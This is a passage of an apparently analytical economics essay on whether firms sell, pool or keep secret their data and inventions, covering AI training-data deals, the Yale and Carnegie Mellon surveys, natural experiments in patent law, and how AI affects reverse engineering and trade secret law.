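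The calculation assumes that the company keeps earning 12 from its own use of the results. But 2 of that 12 came from their value as exclusive training data. If the licence ended the exclusivity, the total would be (10 + 3)/0.17, or about 76.5, and the company would refuse even with the smaller leak risk. This is a small-scale version of the hoarding Jones and Tonetti describe. The licence becomes a bad deal if it reduces the company's other income by more than 1.4 a year.

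A company that has closed has no customers to lose to a competitor and no longer earns anything from its secrets, so p is zero and any fee is worth accepting. This may be why failed start-ups and a bankrupt airline feature so heavily in the market. Their sales are therefore weak evidence of what a healthy bank or drug company will do with records that give it an advantage. Brokers' pitches to healthy companies are only slightly better evidence, because those companies can turn them down.

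Selling through a broker adds a risk of leaks, because the owner has to trust the broker's security as well as the developer's. Huxiu reports that Mercor suffered a leak of four terabytes of data, that a class action followed and that Meta suspended its work with the company.

A company's secrets can get out even if it never sells its data, because its former employees may teach an AI model much of what they know about its work. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told a conference that AI developers hire former employees of banks, consultancies and law firms because the firms themselves don't want to hand over data that could automate their work, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (2025).

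A higher leak rate makes selling more attractive. Doubling the original rate cut the value of secrecy to 48. At the doubled rate, selling the licence that the company refused before, with a fee of 3 and an extra leak risk of 0.05, gives a value of 15/0.30, or 50. An owner with little to gain from publishing would sell the licence. So the tools that make secrets harder to keep may also push some owners to sell before the secrets leak.

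### Training together without showing the data

Companies can also combine what they know without handing over their data. Ten drug companies did this between 2019 and 2022 in a European project called MELLODDY. Each had years of test results on its own molecules, and none wanted competitors to see which molecules it had tested or what for.

The companies used federated learning, which trains a shared model without requiring them to hand over their data. A central server sends every company a copy of the same model. Each company trains its copy on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the changes into a new shared version, and the cycle repeats. Parameter changes can reveal information about the training data, so the project's software masked each company's changes before combining them. The companies also shared only the part of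 the model that learned general features of molecules, and each kept private the part that predicted the results of its own tests.

The project drew on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules. The participants reported that all ten companies got better predictions than they could from their own data alone. The gains were largest for safety tests and for predicting how the body handles a drug. Adding more data kept improving the predictions, but with diminishing returns.

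This kind of pooling keeps both δ and the loss to competitors small for the owner of a secret. A competitor gets a somewhat better model but no list of promising molecules. It probably helped that the ten companies all wanted better predictions for their own research and that none planned to sell the shared model to the others' customers. An insurer that pooled its claims files with an AI developer would be in a weaker position, because the developer might sell the resulting model to every other insurer.

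### Whether buyers pay enough for unusual work

The case for selling also assumes that prices reflect what data is worth. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which data sells for less than it is worth, and the gap is largest for original work.

In their model an AI company wants to estimate X, the best answer to a user's question. Creator i supplies a signal

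s = X + ε + βη.

The creator's own error is ε, and its variance is 1/h, where h is the creator's effort, so more effort means less error. Creators also share an error η, such as a fashion or a common prejudice, and β measures how closely the creator follows it. An original creator has a β near zero. Effort costs the creator (c/2)h². The AI company offers a price per unit of effort and must pay ch² in total to get effort h.

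A fully original creator who puts in effort h adds h to the precision of the company's estimate. The best effort for society maximises h − (c/2)h², which gives 1/c. The AI company instead maximises what it gains minus what it pays, h − ch², which gives 1/(2c). It offers a price that leads to half the ideal effort, because buying less lets it pay less for every unit.

Creators who follow the crowd come closer to the ideal effort, reaching 1/∛2 of it, or about 79 percent, in a very large market of identical imitators. Dai and colleagues compare them to reporters who all cover the same story. The first report is valuable and the rest add almost nothing, so each reporter's ideal effort is already small, and the AI company can't cut it much further without losing part of the story. Dai and colleagues call the gap between 50 and 79 percent the originality penalty.

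Original creators in this model can still be paid more than imitators, and in the large market of imitators they certainly are, but their pay falls further short of what their work is worth than imitators' pay does. This result depends on a single buyer setting every price. Spirit had at least two bidders, and developers who compete for the same expert would have to pay more. The penalty also doesn't affect how much data exists when the data is a by-product, since Spirit's staff would have written the same emails whatever Google paid. It matters more for experts who produce demonstrations to order.

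Dai and colleagues' analysis doesn't give creators the option of keeping their work secret, but low prices would clearly encourage secrecy. With the larger leak risk of 0.05, the laboratory company needs a fee of at least 4 a year. If its results were worth 6 to a developer that offered only 3, the company would refuse, even though a fee between 4 and 6 would benefit both. A well-informed developer would raise its offer, but one that can't judge the results before buying them, the problem Arrow described, might not.

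Companies with run-of-the-mill records have a reason to sell them early. Dai and colleagues point out that when creators' work is similar, anyone who sells their own is also selling some of the information in everyone else's. If one insurer sells its claims files, an AI developer learns much of what a second insurer's files would have shown. The second insurer's files are then worth less, even if it refuses to sell. Companies with unusual records have the most to gain by keeping them. That would be awkward for AI developers, who already have plenty of run-of-the-mill data.

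As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together, as collecting societies do for musicians, and pays more to those who contribute something new. They assume that the intermediary has full information about everyone's work, which no real one would. Paying creators at all is still unusual. Of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list, only seven pay the people who made the material. In the other 17, the publisher or platform keeps the money.

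### Who can see the data after a sale

Spirit's workers had no ownership rights over the messages they had written, but the flight attendants' union sued and 121 members of Congress criticised the deal. Google then agreed to leave out medical files, drug-test results, safety and disciplinary records and identity documents. It also agreed that an independent assessor, chosen jointly with the union, would check that the data no longer identified individuals. A judge approved the sale on 17 November 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). The workers used their influence to narrow the sale, which suggests that individual control won't always put more data on the market. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this, since people who own data weigh payment against privacy.

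Legislators in Washington state want to go further, with a bill that would stop employers from selling workers' records even after removing names (Wilkins 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). Such a ban is different from giving workers the right to sell the records. Jones and Tonetti warn that strict limits on data use protect privacy but may harm society even more than hoarding by firms does.

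The details of the Spirit deal are public because a bankruptcy court had to approve it. Most sales of company records go unreported, according to Financial News. In those cases, a buyer may get millions of messages without journalists, academics or the people who wrote the messages knowing about the sale.

Firms can sell data to one another without letting outsiders see it, which limits what the case for selling can show about oversight. Jones and Tonetti measure how widely firms use data, so five AI developers licensing the same archive in confidence would count as broad use in their model. A researcher who wants to know what the developers' AI systems learned from the archive would still see no more of it than before. MELLODDY also kept its data from outsiders, and even its participants couldn't look at one another's data.

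The public never had access to the private archive, but its sale changes what outsiders can check about the models. Researchers can search Common Crawl, which is public, for a passage that a model repeats or a question from a safety test. As developers add more purchased records to their training data, researchers can search a smaller share of it. But a sale leaves a contract, a seller and sometimes a broker, so a regulator with the power to demand documents has more places to seek them than if the owner had kept the archive to itself.

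## When firms choose patents and when they choose secrecy

Companies began selling private records to AI developers too recently for us to know how the owners of such records usually behave. We have much more evidence about how inventors choose between patents and secrecy, because economists have been asking firms about it since the early 1980s. Firms relied heavily on secrecy long before anyone wanted their data to train AI.

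### Two surveys of research managers

The economists Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) wanted to measure appropriability, which is how much of the profit from an innovation the innovator can keep from imitators. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* reports their survey, which became known as the Yale survey, of 650 research executives at publicly traded American manufacturers in 130 lines of business. Each executive rated six ways of protecting the profits from a new product or a new process, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The questions were about the executive's whole industry, so nobody had to reveal their own company's practices.

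Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh followed in 1994 with the Carnegie Mellon survey of 1,478 American industrial research laboratories, published in 2000. Respondents estimated the share of their own recent innovations for which each method of protection had worked. *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2014), a review of this research, gives the results for 1,165 of the larger firms.

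| Method | Yale, products (1 to 7) | Yale, processes (1 to 7) | Carnegie Mellon, products | Carnegie Mellon, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time (being first to market) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |

In both surveys, patents ranked below lead time as a way to protect products and processes. Executives in the Yale survey also thought good sales and service protected a new product better than a patent did.

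Executives in the Yale survey rated secrecy as less effective than patents for protecting products, while managers in the Carnegie Mellon survey rated it as much more effective. Yale's score of 3.6 and Carnegie Mellon's share of 51 percent aren't comparable, and the samples differed, but the change in ranking suggests that American manufacturers came to rely more on secrecy for their products between the early 1980s and 1994. Training data wasn't scarce then, so any such change must have had another cause.

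The results also depend on who responds. Most of these surveys went to research managers. When other researchers asked companies' senior intellectual property lawyers, half named patents as their company's most valuable intellectual property and only 12 percent named trade secrets. Hall and colleagues therefore warn against taking the exact percentages too seriously.

The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics still asks companies similar questions. Its report *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* covers companies that did or paid for research and development in 2022. About 45 percent of them called trade secrets very important, while 28.1 percent said the same of utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers how an invention works. More than half said utility patents were not important.

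Four years earlier, NCSES had found higher figures for both, 51.7 percent for trade secrets and 31.3 percent for utility patents. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022, so the declines don't measure how companies responded to AI developers' demand for data. The baseline is that trade secrets were, if anything, becoming less important to American companies that do research just before that demand took off.

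In British surveys from 1998 to 2006, firms also rated secrecy above patents. According to Hall and colleagues, 45 percent of firms that had recently innovated gave secrecy medium or high importance, compared with 26 percent for patents. Only about 4 percent of firms that did research and had produced an innovation applied for a patent.

Ordinary businesses use patents even less. NCSES's *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry* covers almost 4.9 million American companies in 2021. Of these, 1.6 percent had utility patents, 7.3 percent had trade secrets, and 13.9 percent used non-disclosure agreements or clauses that stop employees from joining competitors.

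### Why many inventions are not worth patenting

Levin and colleagues asked the executives what makes patents less effective. The biggest problem was that competitors can legally "invent around" a patent by getting the same result in a slightly different way (average scores of 5.5 for processes and 5.1 for products). The executives worried less that patent documents reveal too much, though this worried them more for processes (4.2) than for products (3.7). For some kinds of innovation, as many as 14 industries reported that patents made copying cheaper or quicker, and a disproportionate number of those industries also complained about disclosure.

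An inventor may disclose an invention and still get no patent. American patent applications become public 18 months after filing, but only about half succeed (Boot and Vladimirov, 2024, *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*).

The earlier model of secrecy can show how much this matters. Suppose a company invents a cheaper manufacturing process, which earns it $10 million a year for as long as no competitor uses it. A patent would protect this income for T years, but the patent office might refuse the application, or competitors might invent around the patent. If k is the share of the income that the company expects to keep after allowing for both risks, then

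value of patenting = k ∫₀^T p e^(−rt) dt = kp(1 − e^(−rT))/r.

With a discount rate of 5 percent and a term of 20 years, a perfect patent (k = 1) is worth about $126 million. Secrecy with a leak rate of 10 percent a year is worth $66.7 million, so the company should apply for the patent. But if the application has only a 50 percent chance of success, and failure lets anyone use the published process, k is 0.5. Patenting is then worth about $63 million, and secrecy is slightly better.

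Setting the two values equal shows that secrecy is the better choice if

λ < r/[k(1 − e^(−rT))] − r.

Secrecy beats a perfect patent only if the leak rate is below 2.9 percent a year. That threshold rises to 10.8 percent if k is 0.5 and to 26.6 percent if k is 0.25. The formula doesn't include legal fees, which would favour secrecy a little more.

How easily an invention leaks depends partly on what outsiders can see. Levin and colleagues explain that firms want customers to see and use a new product, which lets competitors examine it too, while a new process can stay inside the factory. The executives accordingly rated reverse engineering as a better way to learn about a competitor's products (4.8) than its processes (4.1). Independent research, which security can't prevent, scored even higher, at 5.0 for products and 4.8 for processes. Hiring the competitor's research staff scored about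 4 for both.

Many industrial secrets don't seem to last long. In 74 of 129 industries, the typical answer was that a competitor could duplicate an ordinary unpatented process within a year. For a major unpatented process, the typical answer was within a year in only 22 industries and one to three years in 84. These estimates would imply leak rates far above 10 percent if competitors started copying at once. In practice, competitors may not know there is anything to copy, which is one advantage of secrecy.

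Legal protection is much stronger in some industries than in others. On the Yale scale, drug companies gave product patents 6.5 and computer makers gave them 3.4. Drugs were the only heavily sampled industry in which most respondents thought product patents worked better than every alternative. Levin and colleagues think this is because a court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical, but has trouble telling whether parts of two complicated machines work in substantially the same way. They cite Edwin Mansfield and colleagues, who found that patents raised the cost of imitation by 30 percentage points in drugs, 20 in chemicals and only 7 in electronics.

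Differences between countries are harder to explain. Cohen and colleagues later compared American and Japanese firms, using the same measure as the Carnegie Mellon survey. Patents were about equally effective in both countries, but secrecy worked for only 26 percent of product innovations in Japan, compared with 51 percent in the United States. The researchers attributed the contrast to differences in patent law, such as a Japanese rule that let competitors oppose a patent before it was granted. That may be right, but since firms in both countries rated patents almost equally, something must also have made secrets harder to keep in Japan.

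### Chemistry and the periodic table

The economic historian Petra Moser studied the catalogues of world's fairs, which list innovations whether or not they were patented, so this evidence doesn't depend on managers' opinions. In *Innovation without Patents*, Moser (2012) collected more than 8,000 British and American exhibits from fairs between 1851 and 1915, and found that 89 percent of the British exhibits in 1851 had no patent. Moser's slides, published by the US National Academies, show that about 85 percent of American exhibits at the 1876 fair in Philadelphia had no patent either.

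Britain and the United States had different patent laws, but Moser found no sign that this affected inventors' decisions. The biggest differences were between industries. Inventors patented roughly half of all innovations in manufacturing machinery but almost nothing in chemistry in the 1850s, Moser said in an interview for Knowable Magazine's *Do patents invent innovation?*. A competitor could take a machine apart, but working out how a chemical was made was much harder. Moser's example is the blue dye indigo, which people had been trying to reverse engineer for thousands of years.

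*Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (Moser, 2007) argues that the periodic table, published in 1869, made chemical products easier to reverse engineer. If chemists had avoided patents because secrecy worked, they should have patented more once secrecy became less effective. The share of chemical innovations with patents did rise substantially after 1869, including relative to other industries.

The comparison with other industries rules out causes that affected all inventors, such as a general fashion for patents, but not other changes within chemistry, where synthetic dyes and industrial laboratories were transforming the business in the same decades. Still, the Yale results fit Moser's explanation well. Inventors in chemistry had once ignored patents, but by the 1980s chemical firms rated them more highly than firms in almost any other industry did.

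Patent laws may also affect what inventors work on. In *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, Moser (2003) found that inventors in countries without patent laws concentrated on fields where secrecy was effective, such as food processing and scientific instruments. Since patents don't protect data, people who collect it for profit may likewise prefer data that is easy to keep secret.

Patenting also seems to have helped knowledge spread. *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?* (Moser, 2011) studied the American exhibits and found that innovation became less geographically concentrated after chemists began to patent more. People anywhere can read a patent, while secret knowledge usually spreads only when the people who have it move.

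### Small firms, bargaining and defensive publication

Small firms have particular reasons to prefer secrecy. Hall and colleagues describe a survey of small Finnish companies in which 62 percent relied on secrecy and only 16 percent patented. A 2008 survey of about 1,300 American start-ups in biotechnology and software found that cost was the main reason for not patenting. Software companies largely avoided patents because they cost too much to enforce and competitors could easily invent around them. Biotechnology companies worried more about disclosure than cost, but patents were still vital to their strategy.

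Large firms can more easily afford both patents and secrecy. In 2021, according to NCSES's *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by company size*, 1.2 percent of companies with one to four employees had utility patents and 5.5 percent had trade secrets, compared with 1.8 and 9.3 percent of companies with 10 to 19 employees. So a small firm's preference for secrecy doesn't mean it has more secrets than a large one, and many small firms probably have no invention to protect.

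Firms also patent inventions they don't need patents to protect. Mansfield found that companies in industries where patents mattered little still patented 66 percent of the inventions that qualified. One reason is that patents help firms bargain. A chip maker can hardly avoid using technology that other firms have patented, so a newcomer builds up its own patents and trades licences with competitors. Other firms use patents to block rivals or impress customers. Audi once advertised that it had filed 9,621 patents while developing one car, compared with NASA's 6,509 in its whole history.

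Firms may also choose secrecy to commit themselves to risky inventions, according to a theoretical model by Boot and Vladimirov. In the model, patent applications help competitors see what each of them is working on, so they can avoid competing head-on without an explicit agreement. This makes their existing technologies more profitable, but it also makes them more likely to give up on riskier inventions that could replace those technologies. Employees who expect this have less reason to work hard on the risky projects. Some firms therefore choose secrecy, especially when a project's prospects are middling and the temptation to abandon it is hard to predict.

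Inventors can also publish an invention they don't patent, to stop others from patenting it. This is called defensive publication, and it works because patent offices generally refuse patents on things that are already public. In *Looking for Innovation Beyond the Patent System*, Ganglmair and Kann (2025) studied *Research Disclosure*, a journal that has charged firms to print descriptions of their inventions since the 1960s and sends them to patent offices. They found that many of these disclosures appeared before the most similar patents, and that some described valuable technology. They also cite interviews with 56 German industrial firms, seven out of ten of which used defensive publication for up to a third of their inventions.

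Defensive publication shows that inventions without patents aren't always secret. Some British inventors at the world's fairs probably relied on being first, and others may not have cared about copying, so the low patent shares there don't mean that British inventors hid 89 percent of their innovations.

### What carries over to training methods and data

An AI developer's training methods resemble the industrial processes that the Yale executives thought secrecy protected better than patents, because customers see only the finished product. A developer could patent a new training method, but it would struggle to find out whether competitors were using it inside their own data centres, and the patent would disclose the method to them. In the model of how firms choose between patents and secrecy, k is low for training methods.

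Secrets may leak often, though, because researchers change jobs, and a competitor can have the same idea. Secrecy might then give a developer only a few months' advantage, but that could still be valuable when each model is soon out of date. In the Yale survey, respondents who thought secrecy protected processes well also tended to rate lead time and learning from experience highly. For training methods, secrecy may work mainly by making a lead last longer.

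A large developer might patent some methods so that it has something to bargain with if it is sued, and publish others so that nobody else can patent them. The number of patents it holds would therefore be a poor measure of how open it is.

Firms have more reason to keep data secret than training methods, because a competitor can discover a method by experiment but can't recreate ten years of an insurer's claims files that way. Disclosing data also gives away more, since a published dataset gives everyone the asset itself, whereas a patent describes an invention that others may not use without permission. Small owners who can't afford lawyers have a further reason to be careful about whom they show their data to.

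But all this research is about inventions, and most of it compares patents with secrecy. Patenting usually isn't an option for the owner of a dataset, so k is zero and the comparison doesn't apply. The surveys don't measure how often such owners keep their data secret, license it confidentially or publish it, or how much AI developers would have to pay to change the owners' minds.

The surveys contain a little evidence about licensing. The Yale executives thought patents were worse at earning royalties than at preventing copying, and Levin and colleagues took this as a sign that licences are difficult to arrange. A dataset should be even harder to license, because its owner can't rely on a patent if the buyer passes it on. Some owners have still sold data to AI developers.

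Software companies are a closer comparison than drug companies. Hall and colleagues note that a software company can combine copyright with secrecy by selling only the version of a program that computers run and keeping the source code secret. An AI developer can do much the same by selling access to a model without showing anyone the data behind it, but the owner of a news archive can't quite do this, because readers need to see the articles.

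Inventors sometimes publish their work to stop others from patenting it, a practice called defensive publication. This reason for publishing doesn't apply to raw data either, because nobody can patent a company's email archive.

In Moser's history, chemists could turn to patents when their secrets became easier to copy, and the public got a description of each invention in return. But a hospital can't patent its data, so if AI makes that data easier to copy, the public may learn nothing more than before.

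## What changes in law and technology do to the choice

Surveys record what managers thought of secrecy at one moment. They can't show whether a firm that patents its inventions would switch to secrecy if secrecy became more valuable. To find out, economists look for natural experiments, in which a new law or court ruling changes the value of secrecy for some firms more than for others, and compare what the two groups do next.

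None of the experiments so far involved training data. They changed how well secrecy or patents worked, whereas scarce data changes how much a secret earns. In the earlier model, a rise in the yearly income p raises the value of patents and secrets in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Higher income matters only when the alternative has a fixed reward, as publishing did in the laboratory example. The experiments can therefore show whether firms respond to incentives to keep secrets, but not how many would respond to payments from AI developers.

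### Stronger legal protection for secrets

American trade secret law used to come from court decisions, which varied between states and in some states barely existed. In 1979 a national commission published the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that 44 states had adopted by 2010. In most states it strengthened legal protection for secrets. For example, owners no longer had to show that a secret was in continuous business use, and they could sue someone who had improperly acquired it but not yet used it.

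Png (2017), in *Secrecy and Patents*, argues that a law that makes secrets safer has two opposite effects on patenting. Most products combine several technologies, and a company can patent some and hide the others. Under such a law, it will hide more of its technologies. But more products also become profitable enough to launch, and each brings some patents. Hiding an invention is quicker than launching a product, so patenting should fall at first and then recover.

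Png followed 793 companies from 1984 to 1999 and measured how much protection each had gained, based on where it had laboratories. States might have adopted the law for reasons that also affected patenting, so Png predicted each company's protection from three unrelated model laws that states were adopting at about the same time, one of which defined death. States that adopt one model law often adopt others, but a new definition of death shouldn't change what a company patents.

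By this method, the average gain in protection reduced patent applications by 38.6 percent after one year. The estimated drop was 24.6 percent after three years and 5.8 percent after five, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the three other laws, the first-year estimate is only about 7 percent, which could be due to chance. Png thinks the larger figure is closer to the truth, partly because it corrects for hidden differences between states. The larger figure also gives more weight to companies in states such as Illinois, which adopted several of the laws close together. Because the two first-year estimates differ so much, the direction of the effect is much more believable than its size.

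The response also varied by industry and location. Patenting fell by 88 percent in the industry that includes semiconductors but rose by about 26 percent among drug companies. It fell by 70 percent among companies in places that weakly enforced non-compete clauses, and barely fell elsewhere. These clauses stop employees from taking what they know to a competitor, so companies that could already rely on them may have gained little from the new law.

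If companies were switching to secrecy, they should have switched most for inventions that outsiders can't see, which are more often processes than products. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, tested this on 1.45 million patents, separating those that described a process from those that described only a product. They scored each state's legal protection of trade secrets from 0 to 1 and compared states within the same technology class. A full-point rise reduced process patents by 11.9 percent and product patents by 1.4 percent, though the product figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The average state's new law raised protection by 0.42 points, implying a drop of about 5 percent in process patents. Individuals and small firms responded more than large firms did.

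A second statistical method gives larger drops, of about 23 percent for processes and 7.5 percent for products, but process patents still fall more. Patenting in the adopting states had shown no unusual trend before they adopted the law, so the law is a plausible cause. But Ganglmair and Reimers can see only patented inventions. They infer that companies kept the missing processes secret, and can't rule out that companies invented fewer of them.

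The Uniform Trade Secrets Act left reverse engineering and independent discovery legal, so it helped owners mainly against theft and broken promises of secrecy, which account for only some leaks.

### Earlier publication of patent applications

Before late 2000, the US patent office kept applications confidential until it granted a patent, and never published those it rejected. The American Inventors Protection Act requires it to publish most applications 18 months after filing, whether or not they succeed. Congress let applicants opt out if they weren't seeking a patent abroad, partly because critics, including 26 Nobel laureates, had warned that early publication would hurt small inventors.

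Most inventors who could opt out of early publication didn't. About half of the applications filed between the change and 2005 that led to patents had a foreign counterpart. Inventors accepted early publication for about 85 percent of the others. An early draft of Graham and Hegde's research, discussed on the patent law blog Written Description (2012), found that small inventors were no more likely than large companies to choose secrecy and were especially willing to publish their most important inventions. Of the 198 most heavily cited patents that small American inventors applied for in 2001, only one stayed secret until the patent office granted it.

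Early publication was the default, however, and Written Description suggested that some small inventors may not have known they had to file a request to avoid it. The patent office displayed the choice prominently on its forms, which makes this less likely. A bigger limitation is that all these inventors had already decided to seek a patent, which someone who wanted to keep a secret for good would not have done. They expected to disclose their inventions eventually, and the new rule brought publication forward by about 20 months on average.

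Early publication can help an inventor attract investors and licensees, and a patent holder can sometimes claim royalties from the date of publication. It can also help rivals avoid competing directly. In Boot and Vladimirov's model, each firm is tempted to cheat by competing head-on, but a shared record of patent applications makes cheating easier to detect.

This cooperation can lead firms to abandon risky inventions. Suppose a firm with a business worth 10 is halfway through a project that could replace that business with one worth 40. The firm could cancel the project and recover 6 of its costs. If the chance of success is 30 percent, continuing adds 0.3 × (40 − 10), or 9, to the firm's expected value, so it continues. But if cooperation has raised the value of the existing business to 25, continuing adds only 0.3 × (40 − 25), or 4.5, so the firm cancels.

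A firm that relies on secrecy instead gives up the cooperation but has more reason to finish the project. This doesn't change its decision when the project's prospects are very poor or very good. The firm would cancel a project with a 5 percent chance of success and continue one with an 80 percent chance, whether or not it relied on secrecy.

Boot and Vladimirov tested their model on the change in 2000. The change should have mattered most in industries where the patent office took longest to decide, because applications there would otherwise have stayed confidential longest. They measured secrecy as the share of references to trade secrets among all references to trade secrets or patents in companies' annual reports. Companies in the more affected industries wrote more about cooperation and earned higher profit margins, as the model predicts. Their use of secrecy didn't change on average.

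The average combined opposite responses. Boot and Vladimirov divided companies into thirds by how highly investors had valued new patents in their industry. After the change, the middle third patented less and scored higher on secrecy, while the top third did the opposite. But the middle third's score rose mainly because those companies mentioned patents less often, not because they mentioned trade secrets more. A company that was inventing less might show the same pattern.

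### Weaker software patents

In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that an abstract idea doesn't become patentable just because a computer carries it out. The ruling is a good natural experiment because companies couldn't be sure of the outcome in advance, since the appeals court judges had split five to five on part of the case.

In the model of patents and secrecy, the ruling reduced the share of an invention's income that a company could expect to keep by patenting it, so secrecy became the better choice even for some inventions that leak fairly quickly.

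Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, used a language model to find existing patents that resembled applications the patent office had rejected under the ruling. It identified 111,420 patents, about one in six of those examined, that would probably fail if challenged in court. Companies that held more of these patents later patented less than companies that held fewer. Small companies that held more of them also spent more on research and, judging by their annual reports, relied more on non-disclosure agreements. Large companies that held more of them faced fewer lawsuits and sold more, but their research spending did not change.

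Acikalin and colleagues see the non-disclosure agreements as a move towards secrecy. That is probably right for companies that had just lost patent protection, but firms also use these agreements to share confidential information. A company that signs more of them may be sharing more with its partners even as it hides more from the public.

Lawsuits provide similar evidence. Risch (2022), in *From Patents to Secrets*, studied patent cases before and after the Supreme Court began in 2010 to narrow what inventors could patent. Companies that sold products or services and held software patents became 50 percent more likely to add a trade secret claim to their patent suits, while other plaintiffs showed no increase. Part of the increase could reflect legal tactics, since a company with a weaker patent claim has more reason to add a second claim. Companies that sue may also differ from those that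 don't.

These results come closest to the situation of a data owner, who can't use a patent at all. When patents became less useful, affected companies seem to have turned to contracts and trade secret law. But they were already protecting their inventions, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what people who used to share knowledge freely would do.

### What secrecy costs later inventors

In July 1940, Congress allowed the patent office to order inventors to keep their applications secret if publication might harm national defence. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders during the Second World War, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. They covered inventions as varied as radar and synthetic materials. Inventors who disobeyed could go to prison for up to two years. Officials rarely lifted an order early, because four agencies had to agree and it was safer to leave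 the order in place. In November 1945, the office cancelled almost all the orders at once.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared firms that received many secrecy orders with firms that received few, and patents that stayed secret for a long time with other patents. Firms that received many orders moved their patenting into other technologies, a shift that lasted until at least 1960. Large firms were less affected. For firms outside the government's wartime research programme, later patents were also less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for long periods. Gross thinks this is because people who might have improved on those inventions didn't know about them, so a generation of follow-on inventions was missing.

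The orders kept the inventions secret. New technical terms in the titles of the secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until after the war.

Gross's results probably overstate the harm from voluntary secrecy. The orders also prevented firms from getting patents, and a case study of the chemical company Du Pont suggests that they delayed sales. A company that chooses secrecy can still use its invention and sell the resulting products, and others may learn from those products. According to Ganglmair and Reimers, better protection for secrets may also encourage companies to invent more. In their simulations, this can outweigh the loss of disclosure, especially in industries where inventors seldom build on each other's work.

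Like outside researchers who study AI, follow-on inventors depend on knowledge that others chose to publish, and they cannot easily tell what they are missing.

### What AI can and can't rebuild

Those legal changes affected many industries at once, but AI's effect depends much more on the kind of secret. AI makes some secrets much easier to discover, especially those that people can work out from a finished product.

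Software is the clearest example. Companies often sell a program without its source code, the version that programmers write and can read, and reconstructing that code used to take a lot of skilled work. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the code of commercial video games, a task that had taken volunteer teams years, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026). AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products that mostly worked had also appeared. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) notes that games suit AI agents because the agents can automatically check their work against the original.

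An AI developer's training data is much less exposed, because it stays on the developer's servers and customers see only the model's answers. A competitor can train its own model on those answers (distillation), but this doesn't give it the original documents. The developer's training methods and settings also stay on its servers, although competitors may rediscover them by experiment.

A variation on the earlier model shows how much this matters. Suppose a program and a dataset each earn their owner $12 million a year while they remain secret, and the discount rate is 5 percent. Both have a leak rate of 10 percent a year, but the program leaks mostly through reverse engineering and rediscovery, while the dataset leaks mostly through theft and departing staff. Now suppose AI triples the chance of reverse engineering and rediscovery for both.

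| Secret | Theft and departing staff | Reverse engineering and rediscovery | Total leak rate | Value of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, before AI | 2% | 8% | 10% | $80 million |
| Program, with AI | 2% | 24% | 26% | $38.7 million |
| Dataset, before AI | 8% | 2% | 10% | $80 million |
| Dataset, with AI | 8% | 6% | 14% | $63.2 million |

The program loses more than half its value as a secret, and the dataset loses about a fifth. The dataset's owner also has more to gain from investing in security. Halving the risk from theft and departing staff would add $16.8 million to the dataset's value, bringing it back to $80 million, but would add only $1.3 million to the program's. So AI could lead software companies to worry less about guarding their code and data owners to become stricter about who sees their files.

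The figures are illustrative and are based on a constant risk of theft. AI can help both thieves and the owners trying to catch them. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), one lawyer says that monitoring systems can now detect suspicious activity and cut off access before a theft is complete.

### Whether AI makes secrets too easy to find

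A company can lose legal protection for a secret because competitors could easily discover it, even if none of them has. American law protects information as a trade secret only if it isn't generally known or "readily ascertainable" by proper means. According to Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, most courts decide whether information is readily ascertainable by asking how much time, effort and money a competitor would need to discover it.

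Until now, courts have judged secrets by what human competitors could find. One court decided that a fireworks company's list of potential customers was not readily ascertainable, because finding them had taken hundreds of hours of cold calls and other work. Sprankling thinks AI could now produce such a list quickly, and expects courts to start judging secrets by what AI can find. The list would then lose its protection, and some price data, cost data and business methods might too.

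AI also makes it harder to justify a principle that has helped owners of trade secrets. Under that principle, a secret does not become readily ascertainable just because someone could in theory piece it together from scattered published clues. This makes sense if a person would need months to do so, but much less if an AI system could do it in an afternoon.

Companies that use AI to create trade secrets may also have trouble showing that the information was hard to obtain. An owner used to be able to point to the time and money it had spent. If the owner got the information from a public chatbot, it may have to show that a competitor couldn't get the same answer with a similar prompt.

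Courts had not settled these questions by March 2026, when Bloomberg Government interviewed trade secrets lawyers. One of them, John Marsh, said the idea of a customer list as a trade secret was "on borrowed time." Another, Avery Williams, expected an owner to struggle to argue that information was hard to obtain if someone coding in a basement with Claude could find it. Williams thought the owner would have a much better case if finding it took a team of research scientists with a specially adapted model.

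Courts could also decide that some uses of AI are an improper way to learn a trade secret, even if the secret was not locked away. In 1970, an American appeals court found that photographing a half-built factory from the air could be an improper way to learn trade secrets. A competitor who used AI to piece together a secret might face the same objection, although reverse engineering a product that anyone can buy is normally legal.

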